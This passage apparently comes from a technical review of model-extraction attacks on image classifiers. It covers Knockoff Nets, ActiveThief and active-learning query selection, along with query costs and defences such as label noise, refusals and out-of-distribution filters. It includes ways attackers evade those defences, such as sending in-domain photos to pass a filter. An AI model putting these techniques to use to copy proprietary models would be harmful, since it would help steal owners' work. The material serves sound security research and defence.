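| Caltech256 | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
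| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retinopathy | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the pattern to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 classes. This explanation fits the results for birds and Caltech256, but not the rest of the table. The CIFAR-10 substitute lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign substitute lost less than one point with 43. The full-vector results for birds and CIFAR-10 are about 16 and 17 points below those in the same paper's reproduction, and the paper does not explain why.

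Many commercial services return only a list of top labels, which at the time meant ten at Clarifai and up to twenty at Google. Such lists probably offer little protection, given how well the knockoff did with the top five classes. Atli and colleagues expected the lists to make these services more resistant to the attack, but they tested only the extreme case of a single label.

Hiding the probabilities also makes the service less useful to honest customers. In *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that acts only when its classifier is confident enough. They consider truncation and random noise ineffective against current attacks, and propose carefully chosen changes to the probabilities instead.

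### Picking better photographs, and detecting bad ones

Orekondy and colleagues suggested that any large, diverse set of images makes a good query set. When Atli and colleagues instead queried the other four victims with a narrow set, retina photographs, the substitutes' accuracy was only between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even a diverse set like ImageNet can cover some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 victim seldom classified ImageNet images as horses or deer, and the substitute trailed the victim most on those classes, by 17 points for horses and 11 for deer.

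*DeepTracer* reports a similar range. Against the seven-layer CIFAR-10 victim, a substitute with the same architecture reached 83.5% when the queries were CIFAR-10 images, 81.4% with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 31.9% with the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Copying was less successful on the harder task of sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three victims had accuracies of 57% to 64%, but their substitutes reached only 18% to 20% when the attacker sent everyday scenes from another collection, COCO.

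Irrelevant photographs are also easier to spot. Atli and colleagues built a filter for the victim's owner, a pretrained network with a new final layer that separates the kind of images the victim classifies from everything else. For the bird classifier, it flagged 93% of the attacker's ImageNet pictures and let through 93% of the legitimate ones. The corresponding figures were 96% for CIFAR-10 and 99% for traffic signs and retinas. For Caltech256, whose classes overlap heavily with ImageNet's, it flagged 63% and let through 56%, little better than chance.

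The filter judges each image separately, so an attacker can't evade it by spreading queries over many accounts, which could work against PRADA. But an attacker who knows that the victim classifies birds can get past the filter by sending pictures of birds. Atli and colleagues considered this case more realistic and concluded that such an attacker could copy complex classifiers undetected.

### Medical scans and 5,000 queries

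*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who knows the victim model's subject area but has few queries and receives only hard labels. The main victim model detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images with 90.2% accuracy. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos and could submit 5,000 of them to the model.

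Random selection produced substitutes with 62.3% to 71.3% accuracy, depending on the architecture. QueryWise also trains on the frames the attacker never sent to the victim. A first substitute trains on the victim's labels and then predicts probabilities for the remaining frames. A second substitute trains on the victim's labels and the more confident predictions, aided by a slowly updated average of its earlier weights. This raised the best accuracy to 77.1%.

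Raj and colleagues stress that this exceeds the 70.0% and 68.3% accuracy of two radiologists in earlier work. Judging by the reported percentages, the test set had 122 images, so the copy classified about nine more correctly than the better radiologist. It caught more cancers than either radiologist but also raised more false alarms, and it was 13 points less accurate than the victim model it was supposed to replace.

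A second victim, which recognises COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, was no easier to copy. The victim had 89.9% accuracy, and the substitute trained on random queries had 66.0%. The QueryWise substitute was less accurate, at 63.9%, although its predictions matched the victim's slightly more often. On COVID-19 cases, the victim was right 83.4% of the time and the QueryWise substitute 33.1%.

The same restrictions also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. With 5,000 random queries and hard labels, substitutes reached 39.8% on Caltech256, 14.7% on birds and 33.4% on indoor scenes. The original knockoffs had reached 75.4%, 68.0% and 66.5% with twelve times as many queries and full probability vectors. The comparison changes both conditions at once, but it shows how much the original results depended on that greater access.

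Three defences that distort the victim's probabilities had inconsistent effects. Without a defence, random queries to a simplified version of the gallbladder classifier produced a copy with 75.4% accuracy. One defence cut this to 62.3% and another to 69.7%, but the third raised it to 78.7% and lowered the victim's own accuracy by nine points. The defences ranked in a different order for two other ways of choosing queries.

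### Spending more queries

Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, runs the adaptive version with the loss reward. In the *DeepTracer* experiments with Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, a substitute's accuracy rose to 74.7% at about one million queries, then levelled off in tests of up to 40 million. The victim was about 11 points more accurate. *DeepTracer* attributes the plateau to the victim's own accuracy and to the limited size and variety of the query images.

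A million queries would cost $1,000 at the AWS rate quoted earlier, so an attacker could afford to reach the plateau if nobody noticed. However, substitutes trained on more queries also copied more of the victim's watermark. They gave the watermark's telltale answer on 31% of the owner's test inputs after 200,000 queries and on more than 90% after a million, both above the 20% the owner needed to claim a substitute as a copy.

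Data-free attacks need no photographs because they train a second network to generate the queries. However, Khaled and colleagues point out that these attacks need millions of queries. When Raj and colleagues gave one such attack 500,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, its copy reached 12.9% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a copy made with 5,000 randomly chosen real images.

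## Active learning: choosing queries that teach the substitute more

An attacker who sends photographs at random spends many queries on pictures that the substitute already labels the way the victim does. Active learning tries to avoid this waste by letting the learner choose which inputs to have labelled. Researchers developed it for projects where people label the data and every label costs money. In model extraction, the victim supplies the labels and the attacker pays for each query, so the same methods apply.

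Two 2020 conference papers developed this connection. One analysed simple models mathematically, and the other tested selection rules on neural networks that classify images.

### Why chosen queries can be cheaper

A simple classifier might receive a single number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if the number is above a hidden threshold. An attacker who sends random numbers learns only that the threshold lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and needs on the order of 1,000 queries to narrow that gap to about 0.001. An attacker who chooses each number can send 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024.

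In general, the number of random queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to 1/error, while the number of chosen queries grows in proportion to log(1/error). Making the estimate a thousand times more precise takes a thousand times as many random queries, but only about ten additional chosen queries.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) introduce their argument with the same example in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They then extend it to linear classifiers, which weight each of d input features and answer according to the sign of the weighted sum. Copying such a classifier to within a given error takes roughly d/error random queries or, in favourable cases, roughly d · log(1/error) well-chosen ones.

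An active learner can pick its queries from a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs (pool-based selection) or construct them from scratch (query synthesis). Chandrasekaran and colleagues focus on query synthesis because an attacker can send any input and may know nothing about the victim's data.

### Turning a learner into an attack

"Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction" defines extraction as an experiment in which an attacker queries a server that holds the victim model. The attacker knows the class of models that the victim belongs to, such as all linear classifiers with 64 features, but not which member of the class the server holds. The attacker sends up to q inputs, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, then outputs a model, and wins if that model's error is below a set limit. A method counts as an attack on the class only if it wins with at least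 a stated probability, whichever member the server holds.

Their main observation is that any query-synthesis learner for a class of models is already an attack on that class, with the same number of queries and the same probability of success. The attacker runs the learner and sends its queries to the server. The learner's guarantee still holds because it does not depend on who supplies the labels or on the victim's training data. Every advance in query synthesis therefore also improves an attack, but only on models that someone knows how to learn efficiently this way.

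Such learners exist for linear classifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one that tracks which weight vectors are still consistent with the answers and constructs each query to shrink that set quickly. With 64 features, 900 hard-label queries recovered the weights to within a distance of 0.0001, after scaling both weight vectors to length 1. This cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. Reducing an error of 1 to 0.0001 takes about 13 halvings, so the attack used roughly one query per weight for each halving, much like the search on a line. Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack would need only about 65 queries, but it requires confidence values.

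The team also attacked two kinds of non-linear model, kernel support vector machines and decision trees. To copy a kernel support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between two classes, the attacker generated random points and sent only the one closest to the substitute's current boundary. On four datasets this took between 5 and about 225 times fewer queries than an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues, though the copies were about three to four points less accurate on three of the four. Decision trees took more queries to copy. On census data, copying a tree took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for a method that needs the server to reveal which branch of the tree each input reached.

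None of these victim models was a deep image classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that working out how one answer narrows down the possible models is very complicated for deep networks, and they leave this to future work.

### Adding noise to the answers

The owner of a two-class model could try to confuse the attacker by flipping each label with probability p. If p is below ½, the attacker can send every query many times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this needs at most

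8/(1 − 2p)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, where q is the number needed without noise and δ is the learner's original chance of failure, which at most doubles. At p = 0.4 the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200. For the 64-feature model, with q = 900 and δ = 0.01, the whole bound is about two million queries, or roughly $205.

An algorithm designed for noisy labels did much better. It splits the problem into many lower-dimensional ones and combines the results. With 40% of labels flipped, it recovered the 64 weights to the same precision in 36,546 queries, for $3.65. This is about 40 times the noise-free cost, but still cheap. The algorithm had to know the flipping probability in advance.

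Majority voting works only if the server draws fresh noise for every repeated query. A server that stored its answers, or computed the flip from the input, would return the same wrong label each time, so the attacker would learn nothing by repeating the query.

Noise that depends on the input is harder to beat. In a defence that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2014, the server keeps a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one to answer each query. Nearly all of them agree far from the decision boundary, so ordinary customers rarely notice. Close to the boundary, where a query-synthesis learner sends most of its queries, the answer is nearly random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong label on such queries averaged about ½. The majority answer is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the attacker can't tell which.

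The attack that defeated this defence gave up active learning. It sends random points in all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. The average points roughly in the direction of the true weights, because most of the random points are far enough from the boundary to get informative labels. The defence still took away the advantage of choosing queries, and the attack needed up to 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and about ten million for an error of 0.001.

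Owners can also refuse to answer some queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares refusing a fixed share of queries at random with refusing those closest to the boundary. Refusals near the boundary stop someone who already knows where it is from finding an accepted input right beside it. But each refusal also reveals that the query is near the boundary, which helps an attacker who is still looking for it. On the least favourable data, extraction takes on the order of d/error queries under random refusals but only d · log(1/error) when refusals mark the boundary. For linear classifiers on well-behaved data, ordinary labels already allow the faster rate, so the difference mostly disappears.

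### ActiveThief: choosing from a pool of photographs

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied active learning to neural networks. Its attacker selects queries from a pool of 100,000 downscaled ImageNet photographs and, unlike the adaptive Knockoff attacker, does not need ImageNet's labels. In the main experiments, the attacker receives only hard labels from the victim but knows its architecture.

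The attacker sets aside 20% of the query budget to label validation images and spends 10% on a random starting batch. The rest pays for ten rounds of the following loop:

1. Train a substitute from scratch on all the answers so far.
2. Run the substitute on every photograph not yet sent, which costs no queries.
3. Use a selection rule to pick the next batch, and send it to the victim.

With 20,000 queries, each round adds 1,400 photographs. Pal and colleagues tested three existing selection rules and one combination.

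*Uncertainty* selects the photographs for which the substitute's probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σₖ f̂ₖ(x) log f̂ₖ(x). A photograph with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.75, while one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has about 0.11, so the attacker would send the first before the second.

*K-center* is meant to choose varied photographs. It treats the substitute's probability vector for each photograph as a point in space and picks the photograph whose point is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. It adds that photograph to the chosen set and repeats.

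The third rule uses DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest alteration that changes a model's answer. The attacker runs it on the substitute and selects the photographs that need the least alteration, since they lie closest to a decision boundary. The attacker then sends the victim only the original versions of these photographs.

DeepFool may pick many similar photographs, while k-center may pick varied ones that do little to improve the substitute. The combined rule therefore shortlists photographs with DeepFool, then chooses among them with k-center.

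### How much the selection adds

An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also includes Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the agreement between substitute and victim, with the combined rule in the columns marked "chosen":

| Victim's task | Noise, 100,000 queries | Random photographs, 10,000 | Chosen, 10,000 | Random photographs, 30,000 | Chosen, 30,000 |
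|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20.56% | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.55% | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62% | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% |
| Traffic signs | 45.53% | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% |

The 2019 abstract reports that the method improves on random noise by a factor of 4.70 on average for images, which is the average ratio of the last column to the noise column. Random photographs, with no active learning, already give an average ratio of 4.47, so almost all of the improvement comes from sending photographs instead of noise. Noise is a very weak baseline. According to the *Supplementary material for ActiveThief* (2020), the digit classifier labelled 96% of noise images as a 6, and the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 98.4% of them as frogs. A substitute trained on those labels sees hardly any examples of the other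 classes.

Selecting queries added 11.8 points over random photographs on Fashion-MNIST at 30,000 queries and between 0.8 and 2.9 points on the other tasks. Some of the smaller differences could be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, agreement under the combined rule fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries, so results evidently vary by a few points from run to run. Other work on active learning also reports modest gains. Shafran and colleagues cite improvements on CIFAR-10 of up to 7% when the learner labels a twentieth of the dataset, and up to 5% when it labels a tenth.

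Getting probability vectors from the victim instead of hard labels helped more. With 10,000 queries, it raised the best agreement from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. With hard labels, the attacker needed about 30,000 queries to do as well.

Selection mattered even less for adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues compared their substitutes with ones trained by Papernot's method on a similar number of queries, using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The transfer rates were:

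| How the attacker got the queries | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's method | 40.28% | 82.61% | 84.83% |
| Random photographs | 49.77% | 85.76% | 93.41% |
| K-center | 47.75% | 85.26% | 93.45% |
| DeepFool | 59.55% | 84.25% | 93.83% |
| Combined rule | 53.08% | 84.30% | 93.34% |

Every version of ActiveThief did better than Papernot's method without using any images from the victim's domain. But on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, randomly selected photographs did about as well as those chosen by active learning. PRADA, which detects attacks by looking for unnatural distances between queries, caught Papernot's attack within 710 queries on all three tasks but had not detected ActiveThief after 30,000.

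### Certainty, uncertainty and simpler victims

Uncertainty sampling is compatible with the certainty reward that Orekondy and colleagues used in Knockoff Nets, because the two measure the confidence of different models. The Knockoff reward uses the victim's confidence, which the attacker learns only after querying it, as a sign that similar photographs will be relevant to the victim's task. ActiveThief uses the substitute's uncertainty, which the attacker can compute without querying the victim, as a sign that the substitute still has something to learn. A photograph can score well on both if the victim is confident about it and the substitute isn't. The ActiveThief attacker couldn't have used the certainty reward in the main experiments, though, because a hard label doesn't show how confident the victim is.

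Uncertainty was the least reliable of ActiveThief's selection rules. In the 2019 version, it did worse than random selection in 6 of the 20 image comparisons, while the combined rule did worse in 2.

It works much better on a simpler victim. Gaikwad attacked a logistic regression model that predicts income from 68 features of US census data, with a substitute of the same type. One attacker chose records by ActiveThief's uncertainty rule and another sent random records. Both received hard labels. Averaged over 20 runs, the substitutes disagreed with the victim on the following shares of test records:

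| Queries | 5 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 34.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| ActiveThief | 36.9% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

With five queries, ActiveThief did slightly worse than the random attacker, presumably because a barely trained substitute is little help in choosing useful queries. By 1,000 queries it made a quarter as many errors as the random attacker, and by 5,000 about a twenty-fifth. Theory predicts this widening gap for linear models. The image experiments show no gap as large, but their queries also came from a different kind of source. The census attackers drew queries from the same kind of data as the victim's, while the ActiveThief attacker sent unrelated photographs.

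### Does the attacker's own data explain the success?

Shafran and colleagues argue that most of the reported success of extraction attacks comes from data the attacker already has. Their main victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy. An attacker who queried it with only a random tenth of its training images obtained a substitute with 79.21% accuracy. Using half of the training images raised this to 92.09%.

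The attackers then added other images, such as photographs of house numbers, until the number of queries equalled the size of the victim's training set. The added images improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who held 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one who held half of it.

In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues trained substitutes on the victim's probability vectors, on its hard labels, or on the true labels of the same training images. All three kinds of substitute learned at about the same speed and were about equally accurate. The researchers conclude that the victim is only a "labeling oracle", supplying labels that the attacker could have bought elsewhere. The victim's probabilities helped attackers with very little data, however. When an attacker had 1% of the training images and filled the rest of the query set with noise, probability vectors raised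 accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%.

To find out why unrelated images help, the team modified the victim to give false but consistent answers whenever its confidence was low. Extra queries then helped much less, and sometimes made the substitute worse than one trained on the attacker's own data alone. Unrelated images therefore seem to help only when the victim's answers to them reflect how it treats relevant images. But at a confidence threshold of 90%, the modified victim also gave false answers to 15.9% of ordinary test images, and its accuracy fell to 84.1%, which may explain part of the attackers' losses.

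ActiveThief is a partial counterexample, because a substitute trained on 30,000 random ImageNet photographs agreed with the digit classifier on 97.36% of test images. But digits are an easy task, and Shafran and colleagues also found that simple tasks require little prior data.

The objection also matters less where relevant images are cheap. Shafran and colleagues call collecting images like those in CIFAR-10 "practically free", because anyone can gather them from the internet, while medical images are likely to be expensive. They estimate that paying people to label 60,000 such images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack with 20 million synthetic queries therefore saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while an attack with 3,000 relevant images would break even at $0.80 per query. At the AWS rate of $0.001 per query, the synthetic attack would cost $20,000, and labelling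 the 3,000 images would cost $3. But 3,000 images would not be enough to match the victim, since a substitute trained on a tenth of the victim's training set was still 16 points behind.
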